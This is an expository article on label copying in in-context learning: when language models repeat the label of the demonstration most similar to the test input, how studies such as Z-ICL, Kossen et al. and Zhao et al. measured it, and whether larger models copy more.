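# Label copying from similar demonstrations in in-context learning, and how it changes with model size

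## In-context learning and the labels in a prompt

In-context learning is a way of getting a language model to do a task by putting worked examples in its prompt. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and the prompt is the text it starts from. If the prompt contains several inputs with their answers, followed by one without an answer, the model usually continues with an answer of the same kind. Its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented OpenAI's model GPT-3.

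In label copying, a model learning in context sometimes answers with the label of the example most similar to the new input because that label is in the prompt. It may do so even when the label is wrong. Researchers have tested whether larger models do this more, with conflicting results. Label copying is a little surprising, since a well-known 2022 experiment seemed to show that the labels in a prompt hardly matter.

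### A prompt with three demonstrations

Take sentiment classification, where the task is to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. A short prompt could look like this:

```
The battery was dead within two days. -> negative
A dull, clumsy film from start to finish. -> negative
The staff were kind and the room was spotless. -> positive
The battery lasted less than a week. ->
```

The first three lines are demonstrations, each with an input and its label. The last line contains the test input, which the model must label. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) used the same layout of sentence, arrow and label, with up to twelve demonstrations.

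The experimenter reads the prediction off at the final arrow. At that point the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Most of those tokens are irrelevant, so the experimenter compares only the permitted labels, here "positive" and "negative", and takes the more probable one. With k demonstrations and a test input x, the prediction is

ŷ = the label y with the highest P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x).

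The same probabilities also show how strongly the model prefers one label over the other. Gao and Gao report this as a margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 means that the model assigns the correct label about seven times the probability of the other.

Some studies instead let the model write freely and then check whether its output contains a label. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) does this and leaves outputs without a label out of its scores. Another variant, the channel method, puts each candidate label before the test input and picks the label that makes the input most probable. The usual order, with the input first, is called the direct method. The difference matters because some of the main figures on copying come from the channel method, which does not always behave like the direct method.

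Brown and colleagues called a prompt with several demonstrations few-shot, one with a single demonstration one-shot, and one with only an instruction zero-shot. Demonstrations can help a great deal. On Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 14.6 percent correctly with no demonstrations, 23.0 percent with one and 29.9 percent with 64.

### Choosing the demonstrations

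The simplest way to fill a prompt is to draw demonstrations at random from a pool of labelled examples, as Brown and colleagues did anew for each test input. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, found that accuracy depends on which examples are drawn. On a standard set of film-review sentences, five random choices of demonstrations gave GPT-3 accuracies between 86.9 and 95.8 percent. They also compared the examples nearest to each test question with those farthest from it. On 100 questions from Natural Questions, GPT-3 answered 46 percent correctly with the ten nearest examples in the pool and 31 percent with the ten farthest.

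Their method, nearest-neighbour retrieval, has since become common. A second, smaller neural network, the sentence encoder, turns the test input and every input in the pool into lists of numbers called embeddings. The program picks the k pool examples whose embeddings are closest to the test input's and writes them into the prompt with their labels, so each test input gets its own prompt.

An encoder is useful here only if it places sentences with similar meanings close together. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) trained Sentence-BERT to do this. It embeds each sentence once instead of passing every pair through a network, which cut the time to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences from about 65 hours to about 5 seconds. Its similarity scores agree fairly well with human ratings, though far from perfectly. The best version's rank correlation with those ratings averaged about 0.77, where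 1 would be full agreement.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a test input q and a candidate x with embeddings e(q) and e(x), it is

s(q, x) = e(q)·e(x) / (‖e(q)‖ ‖e(x)‖),

the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It equals 1 when they point the same way, as they must for two identical sentences, and 0 when they stand at right angles. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) has the same formula with a much newer encoder. Other retrieval methods count shared words instead.

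This score depends only on the inputs, so a near neighbour with a wrong label gets into the prompt as easily as one with a right label. Even a correctly labelled neighbour may have a different label from the test input, because two sentences can share nearly all their words and still differ in sentiment. *Rethinking Label Consistency of In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Chen, 2025) makes this its main objection to plain retrieval and proposes mixing label information into the embeddings.

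Retrieving similar demonstrations raises accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3 on long film reviews with three demonstrations taken from a different set of reviews. Accuracy was 87.95 percent with random demonstrations and between 90.20 and 93.43 percent with retrieved ones, depending on the encoder. On Natural Questions, with 64 demonstrations, retrieval raised the score from 28.6 to 41.6 percent. Larger pools of candidate demonstrations also helped, presumably because they are more likely to contain one close to the test input.

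In at least one case, some of that gain already looks like copying. One test question was which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, in India, were modelled on. The retrieved demonstrations included almost the same question, with the answer that the style was Persian, and GPT-3 answered correctly. With random demonstrations, it named a different garden.

But Liu and colleagues also found evidence against copying as the general explanation. They left GPT-3 out and took a majority vote among the labels of the retrieved film reviews. With an encoder that had no special training for sentiment, the vote was right 50.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. GPT-3 was right 91.99 percent of the time with reviews retrieved by the same encoder, so it cannot have been following their labels much. With an encoder trained on sentiment, the vote reached 92.46 percent and GPT-3 reached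 93.43 percent. These two scores don't show whether GPT-3 was copying, because a model that nearly always copies and one that never does can have similar accuracy when the retrieved labels are mostly right.

### Size, base models and instruction tuning

A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights. Brown and colleagues trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the largest of which is GPT-3, each on 300 billion tokens of text. The effect of size is easiest to isolate within a family like this. Models from different developers also differ in their training data and length of training, and either may account for a difference between a small model and a large one.

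A base model has only been trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to carry out requests in the prompt. The two can respond differently to demonstrations even when they are the same size.

### The random-label experiment

By 2022 it was clear that demonstrations help, but much less clear what about them helps. The obvious guess was that the model learns from them which inputs go with which labels, as a conventional classifier does from its training data. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested that guess in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by breaking the link between inputs and labels.

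The experiments used six language models, ranging from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, to the base version of GPT-3. Each model was run with both the direct and the channel method, so the paper refers to twelve models. The tests came from 26 datasets, of which 16 were classification tasks, such as sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection, and 10 were multiple-choice questions. Each prompt held 16 randomly drawn demonstrations, and most experiments were run five times with different draws. Because of a limited budget, the two largest models were tested on only six datasets with three draws.

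The comparison had three conditions: no demonstrations, demonstrations with correct labels, and demonstrations with the same inputs but labels picked at random from the permitted set. As expected, models performed better with correctly labeled demonstrations than with none. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance only slightly, by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

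With only two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct by chance, so Min and colleagues also varied the share of correct labels, down to zero. Even with every label wrong, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, kept 97 percent of the benefit of demonstrations in multiple choice. In classification it lost nearly 10 percent but still did better than it did without demonstrations.

If the pairing of inputs and labels contributes so little, something else in the demonstrations must be doing the work, and the rest of the study takes them apart to find it:

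| What Min and colleagues changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Replaced the inputs with random sentences from news text | A loss of 3 to 16 points in most set-ups |
| Replaced the labels with random English words | A loss of 5 to 16 points with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
| Removed the labels, or removed the inputs | Results close to those without demonstrations, or worse |

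They concluded that demonstrations mainly convey the format of the task, the kind of input to expect, and the set of possible labels. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a paper on detecting illicit promotion, also found the result in the last row, that demonstrations without labels did worse than no demonstrations.

The main result is an average over many datasets, and on one of them, a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. One of the six models, MetaICL, had received extra training on prompts with demonstrations, and its score fell by less than a point, so training can change how much labels matter. Newer experiments, including those in *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), have found larger losses from random labels. The earlier experiment was still very influential as a correction to the idea that a prompt works like a small training set.

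### Why follow a label at all?

A model that classifies correctly from demonstrations with the wrong labels must be using prior knowledge, which is what it would answer from its training, without the labels in the prompt. Experimenters usually estimate this by giving the model the instruction alone and recording its answer. A model trained on millions of reviews needs no demonstration to connect a dead battery with the word "negative", but it does need some sign that the prompt is about sentiment.

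Working that out from the prompt is task recognition. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separate it from task learning, which is picking up a new link between inputs and labels from the demonstrations themselves. They also give recognition an exact form. If only recognition is at work, then

P(y | x, the pairs of inputs and labels) = P(y | x, the inputs, the labels).

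On the right-hand side, the inputs and the labels are separate, so it makes no difference which label belongs to which input. This is close to what Min and colleagues observed. Brown and colleagues had left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training, and the random-label experiment was strong evidence for recognition.

If the first label in the battery prompt is changed from "negative" to "positive", the inputs are still opinions, both labels still occur, and the format is the same. By the equation above, the model should recognise sentiment classification, use its prior knowledge and answer "negative". The changed label should affect the answer no more than any other label, even though its sentence is nearly identical to the test input. Yet models sometimes answer "positive" in such cases. Why would a model follow that label if labels hardly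 matter in general?

Part of the answer may lie in how Min and colleagues chose their demonstrations. They drew 16 at random from pools of a few hundred to nearly 10,000 examples, so the demonstrations would seldom include one very similar to the test input. A model that copied labels only from similar demonstrations would therefore have seemed to ignore labels altogether in their main experiment. In a follow-up, *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) found that correct labels matter more when the demonstrations resemble the test input.

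An experiment in the appendix to the original paper hinted at this. Min and colleagues replaced the input of every demonstration with the test input itself and gave each copy a random label. This did significantly worse than most of the other prompts with demonstrations, although their main result implied that it should do no harm, since the inputs were of the right kind. They suggested that an input repeated so often starts to look like a separator between demonstrations. That is possible, but it is also possible that the model copied the labels of the 16 demonstrations because their inputs matched the test input exactly.

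## What label copying is and how it is measured

In *Z-ICL*, Lyu and colleagues hypothesised that a model's prediction leans heavily towards the labels of demonstrations whose inputs are very similar to the test input. They named this the copying effect. They looked for it because they wanted to build prompts from unlabelled text by giving each sentence a random label, which is harmless only if the model ignores the labels.

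Their illustration comes from CR, a set of customer reviews of products. The test input is "This may be a really cool player, but it's not worth the price." Two prompts contain the same three demonstrations and differ in one label:

| Line of the prompt | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero stars for a piece of software | great | great |
| Advice not to buy the player at any price | great | terrible |
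| No complaints about the player so far | terrible | terrible |
| **The model's answer for the test input** | great | terrible |

The second review is closest to the test input in wording and meaning. When its label changes, the model's answer changes too.

Calling this label copying means claiming that the model gave the label because it was in the prompt. A single prompt can't establish that, because a model that answers "terrible" in the second prompt may have copied the label or may have understood the review. Only a comparison with the first prompt can show whether the label made a difference.

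### Near and distant demonstrations

To test the hypothesis on whole datasets, Lyu and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt on CR and on reviews from Amazon and Yelp. The demonstrations were either random draws from the training data or the nearest neighbours of the test input, and they had either true or random labels. They used GPT-J with the channel method for prediction.

With random demonstrations, replacing the true labels with random ones barely changed the scores, as Min and colleagues had found. GPT-J scored 84.4 percent on CR with true labels and 82.3 percent with random ones, and on the Amazon and Yelp reviews the two scores were less than half a point apart. Scores fell significantly with random labels when the demonstrations were nearest neighbours, as the hypothesis predicts.

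Another result in *Z-ICL* supports this, though less clearly. The demonstrations were sentences from a large collection of raw text, all with random labels. On CR, GPT-J scored 77.8 percent with random sentences and 62.1 percent with the sentences nearest to the test input, which was worse than the 73.2 percent it scored with no demonstrations at all. But GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, did better on Amazon reviews with the nearest sentences than with random ones, by 78.8 to 70.4 percent. The collection also contains legal documents, medical papers and computer code, so a random sentence from it is often nothing like a review. The nearest sentences presumably help by being the right kind of text, and this can hide the harm from their labels.

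These comparisons all show that bad labels on similar demonstrations lower accuracy, but they don't show whether the model copies those labels or whether the labels disrupt its predictions in some other way. To tell which, the experimenter has to check which label the model outputs.

### The planted identical example

Lyu and colleagues did this by taking similarity to its limit. They put a demonstration into the prompt that repeated the test input word for word, with either the correct label or the wrong one, and counted how often the prediction equalled that label. The results on CR, again with the channel method, were:

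| Label of the planted example | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |
| Both together | 82.3% | 88.0% |

GPT-J classifies about 84 percent of these reviews correctly with ordinary demonstrations. When the prompt already contains the review to be classified, paired with the wrong label, GPT-J gives that label about three times out of four (middle row).

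A demonstration whose input is identical to the test input is clearly the most similar one, so the result doesn't depend on a sentence encoder. However, real prompts rarely contain such a demonstration. Models probably copy less from demonstrations that are only similar, so these rates are best read as an extreme case.

The channel method may also raise copy rates. It compares the probability of the whole test sentence after "great" with its probability after "terrible", and the prompt already contains that exact sentence after one of the two. Language models readily repeat text they have just seen. The direct method predicts only the label, so there is less text to repeat, and its copy rates could be lower.

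### From matches to copying

A copy rate measures how often a model's predictions match the labels, but a model can match a label without copying it. For example, a model that ignores its demonstrations and is right 84 percent of the time will match a correct planted label 84 percent of the time, not far below GPT-J's 90.8 percent. It will match a wrong label only 16 percent of the time, when it makes the same mistake. The rate for wrong labels is therefore far more informative, and a combined rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many labels were correct and how many were wrong.

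A simple calculation separates the two sources of matches. It is an illustration and does not come from Lyu and colleagues. Suppose there are two labels, and the model copies the planted label with probability c. Otherwise it answers as if the planted example weren't there, and is right with probability a. Then

match rate for correct labels = c + (1 − c)a

match rate for wrong labels = c + (1 − c)(1 − a).

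Adding the two cancels a and gives 1 + c, so c is about 0.65 for GPT-J (0.908 + 0.739 − 1) and about 0.76 for GPT-NeoX (0.942 + 0.817 − 1). By this estimate, GPT-J copies on roughly two thirds of the reviews and GPT-NeoX on roughly three quarters.

The calculation assumes that the model copies correct and wrong labels equally often, and that its other answers are equally accurate and the reviews equally difficult in both conditions. The first assumption is the most doubtful, because a model might be less likely to copy a label that contradicts its prior knowledge. If the two copying probabilities differ, the formula gives their weighted average, with weight a on wrong labels and 1 − a on correct ones. Since a is well above one half, the estimate mostly reflects how often the model copies wrong labels, which is the more interesting quantity.

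The value of a gives a rough check on the simple mixture. Solving the equations puts it at 0.74 for GPT-J and 0.76 for GPT-NeoX. With randomly drawn, correctly labelled demonstrations, the two models scored 84.4 and 85.5 percent on CR, about ten points higher, so the mixture doesn't fit perfectly. The models may have copied somewhat more on reviews they would otherwise have got right, leaving a harder set on which they didn't copy, or a repeated input may disturb the prediction in some way besides copying.

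Fortunately c doesn't depend much on which explanation is right. Imagine that each review goes through the test twice, once with each label. On some reviews the answer follows the label both times, and on others it stays the same. If the answer never moves against the label, the match rates imply the following for every 100 reviews:

| What the model does | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| Follows whichever label is planted | 65 | 76 |
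| Gives the correct answer both times | 26 | 18 |
| Gives the wrong answer both times | 9 | 6 |

This count works even if copying is more common on some kinds of review than others. If the answer sometimes moves against the label, c is the share of reviews whose answer moves toward the label minus the share whose answer moves against it.

The larger model copies more by all of these measures. This suggests that copying increases with model size, but two models and one dataset are too little evidence to establish a trend.

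### One repetition and four

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, ran a similar test on newer models. They gave Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models prompts with ten demonstrations from SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences. The test input appeared among the prompt's contents zero, one or four times. A model that looked up the matching line would always answer correctly when there was a match.

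They tested three kinds of labels. The default labels were "negative" and "positive". The flipped version swapped these throughout the prompt, and the arbitrary version used labels unrelated to sentiment, such as A and B. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with the labelling in the prompt, so with flipped labels a model had to call a positive review "negative".

One repetition raised accuracy for flipped and arbitrary labels but made no difference for default labels, where accuracy was already high. Accuracy stayed below 100 percent for all three kinds of labels. With four repetitions, it reached 100 percent for all three, with almost no variation between models.

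Kossen and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not a nearest-neighbour predictor, which always returns the label of the closest example. They considered the behaviour sensible, since a single example could be mislabelled but four that agree probably aren't. The *Z-ICL* figures are compatible with this conclusion, as GPT-J and GPT-NeoX each followed a single wrong label on most reviews but not all.

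The two experiments measure somewhat different things, though. Kossen and colleagues swapped the labels of every demonstration in their flipped prompts, including those that didn't repeat the test input. A model could therefore reach the planted label either by copying it or by inferring from the other demonstrations that the labels were swapped. Even with both routes available, one repetition wasn't always enough. The perfect score with four repetitions is weaker evidence of copying, because four demonstrations with the same label also make that label more common in the prompt.

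The published result is an average over models, so it doesn't show whether the larger models followed a single repetition more often than the smaller ones. It does show that differences between models nearly vanish once the prompt repeats the evidence often enough, so a test meant to compare models should use only one planted example.

### Frequent labels and recent labels

Models also repeat labels for reasons unrelated to similarity. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) identified two such biases in GPT-3: a tendency to predict the label that occurs most often in the prompt (majority-label bias) and a tendency to predict labels that occur near the end (recency bias). Recency bias can be stronger than majority-label bias. In one case, most of the demonstrations were positive but the last was negative, and nearly 90 percent of the predictions were negative.

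A preference for the majority label could also explain the product-review example from *Z-ICL*, because changing the nearest label also changed the majority. Two of the three labels are "great" in the first prompt and "terrible" in the second, and the model answers with the majority label both times. Recency can't explain the example, since the last label is "terrible" in both prompts. A cleaner version would swap the labels of the nearest demonstration and a distant one with a different label, which keeps the number of each label the same.

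The bias towards frequent labels matters less in the planted test when the prompt is long, because one label out of 16 changes the balance only slightly. The planted example's position is a bigger concern. Kossen and colleagues switched from default to flipped labels, or the reverse, halfway through a prompt and found that predictions leaned towards whichever labelling came last, even when the prompt contained equally many demonstrations of each. A planted example may therefore have more influence near the end of the prompt than at the start, and an experiment that always puts it in one place will mix the effect of position with that of label copying.

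The term "copy rate" has more than one meaning. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) studied models that classify images from labelled demonstrations. It defined the copy rate as the share of predictions equal to the label of the most recent demonstration, regardless of how similar that demonstration is to the image being classified. One of the models, Qwen2-VL-2B, sorted photographs into four classes with 94 percent accuracy without demonstrations. With one demonstration, its accuracy dropped to 43 percent, and 83 percent of its predictions equalled that demonstration's label.

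The mixture idea fits these numbers well. If the demonstration belongs to the same class as the test image a quarter of the time, a match rate of 83 percent implies that the model copies on about 77 percent of the images. If it is 94 percent accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy should be about 41 percent, close to the 43 percent that Rostami measured.

This model seems to copy labels, but results from prompts with one demonstration can't show why, because that demonstration is also the most recent, the most similar and the source of the most frequent label. With more demonstrations, these explanations can be told apart, and the copying rate fell to between 35 and 42 percent, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Those figures measure copying by position, so they can't support or refute a claim about copying from similar demonstrations.

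### Copying any label in the prompt

Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, used a broader definition, in which an answer shows copying bias if it is wrong and matches any label in the prompt. In their main example, the model has to count the vowels in a place name. In the prompt, New York is labeled 2, Lyon is labeled 1, and Florida is left for the model to label. The correct answer is 3, so 1 or 2 counts as a copying error.

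This works reasonably well for tasks with many possible answers. In three such tasks, including turning singular nouns into plurals, Ali and colleagues found that most errors made by three small models were of this kind. A model that answers "cats" when asked for the plural of "house" has very likely copied the word from the prompt.

The definition is too broad for classification. When a task has two labels and the prompt contains both, every wrong answer matches a label in the prompt, so every mistake counts as copying regardless of its cause. The definition is also too narrow, because a correct answer never counts as copying, even if the model copied it from the nearest demonstration. Both problems affect comparisons between model sizes. Weaker models make more mistakes, so on a two-label task they would show more copying bias by definition, even if the demonstrations had no effect on their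 answers.

### Copying and learning a rule

A model may also agree with the labels in a prompt because it has learned from them. If every positive review is labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive", a model that answers "negative" for a new positive review may have learned that the labels are swapped. In that case, it has correctly followed the pattern in the demonstrations, possibly without relying on any one of them.

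*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) uses a measure that separates only some of these possibilities. Its false prompts apply one fixed permutation to the class labels, so that all sports articles, for example, might be labelled business. On tasks with more than two labels, the permuted score is the share of predictions that match the label the permutation assigns to the input's true class. A confused model would spread its answers over all the labels, while a model that follows the prompt would mostly give that one. The score therefore distinguishes following the labels from confusion, but not copying a neighbour from learning the permutation, because both lead to the same label.

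A test can distinguish copying from following the rule only when the two give different answers. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built such a test from made-up words. The prompt defines several word endings, and the closest example has one ending that is wrong for the new word. They measure copying as the probability of the copied answer divided by the combined probability of the copied and correct answers. Unlike a copy rate, this measure can also show when a nearby example makes its answer more likely without changing the model's prediction.

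The planted test in *Z-ICL* comes close to such a case when the planted label is wrong. The model's prior knowledge favours the correct label, while the identical demonstration has the wrong one. If the other demonstrations are labelled correctly, the rule they follow also gives the correct label, so only copying leads to the wrong answer. If every label in the prompt is flipped, the rule gives the same wrong label as the planted demonstration, and the test can't distinguish copying from following the rule.

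Label copying is a matter of degree. Any method that learns from 16 examples, including an ordinary statistical classifier, will change its prediction somewhat if the label of an example very similar to the test input changes. Under the copying hypothesis, this change is large, and much larger than the change from relabelling a dissimilar example. Two models can therefore differ in how much one similar example affects their predictions without one being a copier and the other not.

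### Hard cases for the definition

The first hard case is a correct label. Suppose a model classifies a review correctly without help, and is then given a prompt that includes the same review with its correct label. Removing the planted example leaves the answer unchanged, which suggests that copying was unnecessary. But changing the example's label may change the answer, which suggests that the model did copy. Both can be true of the same review, because the model's own classification and the planted label are each enough to produce the correct answer, and each test removes only one of them.

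Changing the label is the better test because the definition concerns how the model uses a label in its prompt. By that test, copying a correct label also counts. Copying correct labels doesn't lower accuracy, so it can't be detected from accuracy figures until a prompt contains a wrong label.

A demonstration with similar wording to the test input but the opposite meaning is a harder case. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "The actor's performance is truly mesmerizing" and "The actor's performance is truly forgettable". If the first is the test input and the second is a demonstration correctly labelled "negative", a model that copies the label will be wrong. Copying can therefore cause errors even when every label in the prompt is correct.

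This demonstration is the most similar in wording, but a paraphrase such as "The actor's portrayal captivates the audience completely" is much closer in meaning. Zhao and colleagues tested which of these two kinds of demonstration models copy labels from more often. They had GPT-4 write 20 sets of sentences for each of four datasets. Each set contained a test input, a paraphrase of it and a sentence with similar words but a different label. They added a random sentence from the dataset for comparison. They labelled the paraphrase "s", the similarly worded sentence "l" and the random sentence "b", so that the models could not answer from prior knowledge of the task. Each demonstration appeared three times, because with single demonstrations the models tended to continue the labels "a", "b", "c" with "d".

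Models chose the letter of either similar sentence much more often than the letter of the random one. All of them favoured the paraphrase over the sentence with similar wording, generally by a small margin, and instruction-tuned models tended to favour it more. Each letter always labelled the same kind of sentence, so this small margin could also come from a preference for "s" over "l". The large gap between similar and random sentences is harder to explain by a letter preference.

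Copying from ordinary neighbours is harder to measure because the experimenter needs a sentence encoder to decide which demonstration is most similar, and the model may respond to a different kind of similarity. If the encoder picks a paraphrase but the model copies from a sentence with similar wording, the copy rate will not include that copy. The planted identical example avoids this problem because it is closest in both wording and meaning.

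The last hard case is the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies by design. It predicts yⱼ, the label of the labelled example j with the highest similarity s(x, xⱼ) to the test input x. Its copy rate is 100 percent for both correct and wrong labels, so c equals 1. Its accuracy depends on its labels and its measure of similarity, as the experiment by Liu and colleagues showed with votes among retrieved film reviews.

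Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) proved in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* that ordinary gradient-descent training can lead a single attention layer to behave like a one-nearest-neighbour classifier. An attention layer is the part of a transformer that lets one position in the text draw information from earlier positions, each of which it gives a weight. If nearly all the weight goes to the closest example, the output is that example's label. The theorem concerns a small network trained on labelled data in an idealised setting, so it shows that the architecture can copy labels in this way but doesn't establish how much language models do so.

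*One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extends the idea to several neighbours. At each step, the network's attention picks the closest example it hasn't used yet and adds that example's label to a running total. A penalty on used examples keeps it from choosing them again. One bad label is less likely to mislead this kind of classifier, because a single planted copy of the test input is only one vote among several, while four copies with the same label will usually win. Kossen and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in language models. The resemblance doesn't show that language models use the same voting method, but it does show that they could rely heavily on neighbours and still not always follow a label that is planted only once.

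## The experiment in which larger models copied more

*Z-ICL* compared only two models. Zhao and colleagues planted identical examples in the prompts of eight models. They found that larger models copied a wrong label more often on tasks that the models apparently couldn't identify from the prompt, but were better at ignoring it on tasks they could identify.

The experiment was part of an attempt to explain why similar demonstrations with correct labels help so much when random labels often do little harm. Zhao and colleagues argue that models can both learn from demonstrations and use them to recognise the task, depending on whether the prompt contains a demonstration similar to the test input and whether the model recognises the task. This gives four cases:

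| | Similar demonstration in the prompt | No similar demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| **Task recognised** | The model uses its prior knowledge and the similar demonstration's label | The model uses its prior knowledge |
| **Task not recognised** | The model copies the similar demonstration's label | The model fails, and tends to give the first label in the prompt |

A demonstration counts as similar if it is close to the test input in either wording or meaning. Zhao and colleagues chose this definition after their test with the labels "s", "l" and "b", in which models selected both kinds of similar sentence more often than a random one. Deciding whether a model recognises a task is harder, and they invented a measure for it.

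### Peak inverse rank

A transformer processes a prompt in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called the hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix to score every token in its vocabulary, and those scores give the prediction. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies the same matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers, so researchers can see which tokens rank highest partway through.

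Peak inverse rank, or PIR, uses this to look for a word that names the task:

1. Choose the word, such as "capital" for a task about capital cities.
2. At each layer, take the hidden state at a demonstration's label and rank the whole vocabulary with the logit lens.
3. Find the rank of the chosen word and invert it, so that first place gives 1, second place 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01.
4. Keep the highest value from any layer.

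As a formula, with hₗ for the hidden state at layer l,

PIR = the maximum over l of 1 / rank(task word, hₗ).

In the main example, the prompt pairs France with Paris and Germany with Berlin, and leaves Italy for the model to complete. At the label "Berlin", the word "capital" reaches first place in layer 17 of Llama-2-7B, so the PIR is 1. Replacing "Paris" with "bar" and "Berlin" with "foo" lowers the PIR at "foo" to close to 0. The format and the countries are unchanged, but the labels no longer suggest capitals.

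Zhao and colleagues used the measure to sort five datasets into recognised and unrecognised tasks:

| Dataset | Label at which they measured | Word they looked for | PIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | Berlin | capital | 1 |
| Colours of objects | Red | color | 1 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | negative | positive | 1 |
| TREC (types of question) | Human | question | near 0 |
| EmoContext (emotions in messages) | others | emotion | near 0 |

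They wrote the first two datasets themselves, with 50 pairs each. TREC sorts questions into six types by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. EmoContext has four labels: happy, sad, angry and others.

The sorting is based on little evidence. Each value in the table comes from a single prompt with one demonstration, run on Llama-2-7B. The experiments then use the same division into recognised and unrecognised tasks for all eight models. If Falcon-40B recognised TREC and GPT2-XL didn't, this procedure would miss the difference, which could matter for a claim about size.

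The choice of word also affects the result. On SST-2, "sentiment" didn't show up clearly, so the researchers looked for "positive" at the label "negative" and counted that as recognition. But "positive" is the opposite of "negative" and might rank high next to it in almost any text. The equivalent for TREC would have been to look for another label, such as "Location", at "Human". EmoContext was at a disadvantage because its label "others" doesn't name an emotion. A later check partly answers that objection, because "emotion" also stayed near 0 at the label "sad".

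The logit lens also has a more general problem. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails to produce plausible predictions for some other models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it works, it favours some words more than the model's final output does. A low PIR may therefore mean that the lens can't decode a layer, not that the model hasn't recognised the task. A high PIR is stronger evidence of recognition, especially when it disappears with "foo" and "bar".

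### Are the two questions independent?

The four cases only make sense as a grid if a similar demonstration doesn't by itself make the model recognise the task. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TREC and EmoContext by replacing the demonstration with the test input, correctly labelled. The PIR stayed near 0. They concluded that recognition depends on the task rather than on whether similar examples are present.

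However, this test could not have detected an effect of similarity. These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Because the demonstration comes before the test input, the hidden state at the demonstration's label can't reflect how similar the two are. A similar demonstration might still help the model recognise the task at the end of the prompt, where it produces its answer, but PIR measured at an earlier label would not detect this.

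The four cases could still be right, but this means that their independence is an assumption, and that "recognised" and "unrecognised" are best read as names for two groups of datasets.

### Unrecognised tasks: copying rises with size

The eight models were GPT2-XL (1.6 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion), Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Falcon-40B, plus instruction-tuned versions of the last three. The prompts used neutral words such as "Sentence:" and "Label:" to avoid revealing the task. For TREC and EmoContext, each prompt had 12 demonstrations, one of which was the test input with a randomly chosen wrong label. Zhao and colleagues measured how often the model answered with that wrong label, averaged over both datasets and five random draws.

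All eight models often copied the planted label, presumably more than 40 percent of the time, since the bar chart of results starts at that value. The rate rose with model size, and the largest models copied almost every time. The planted label is always wrong in this experiment, so these models were almost always wrong.

Models could sometimes give the planted label by chance. TREC has five wrong labels for each question and EmoContext has three for each message, so a model that ignored the planted example would match its label at most 20 percent of the time on TREC and 33 percent on EmoContext, or about 27 percent on average. By the mixture calculation used for *Z-ICL*, a match rate of 95 percent would then mean copying on at least 93 percent of inputs. Chance matters more at lower match rates, and a rate of 40 percent could mean copying on as few as 18 percent. The largest models therefore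 do copy almost every time, and copying may increase with model size even more steeply than the chart suggests.

### Recognised tasks: larger models resist

Each prompt for capitals, colours and film reviews had six demonstrations. The three conditions were a planted similar demonstration with the correct label, one with a wrong label, and no similar demonstration. The measure this time was accuracy.

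A correct planted label generally raised accuracy, but slightly lowered it in the two Llama 2 chat models. A wrong one lowered accuracy below the level without similar demonstrations, but not to zero. Zhao and colleagues describe the models as confused, because they relied fully on neither prior knowledge nor the planted label. Smaller models tended to give the wrong label, while larger ones tended to give the answer they had learned in training.

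The intermediate average may not mean the model is confused, since a model that copies only part of the time would also score in between. If the model copies on a share c of inputs and has accuracy a on the rest, it scores c + (1 − c)a when the planted label is correct and (1 − c)a when it is wrong.

These formulas also show why accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model copies. Suppose a small and a large model both copy on half the inputs, but when they don't copy, the small one is right 60 percent of the time and the large one 95 percent. If the planted labels are wrong, the small model would score 30 percent and the large one 47.5 percent. The large model would seem to copy less, although both copy equally often. Larger models probably name more capitals correctly when they don't copy, which could account for some of their apparent resistance to copying.

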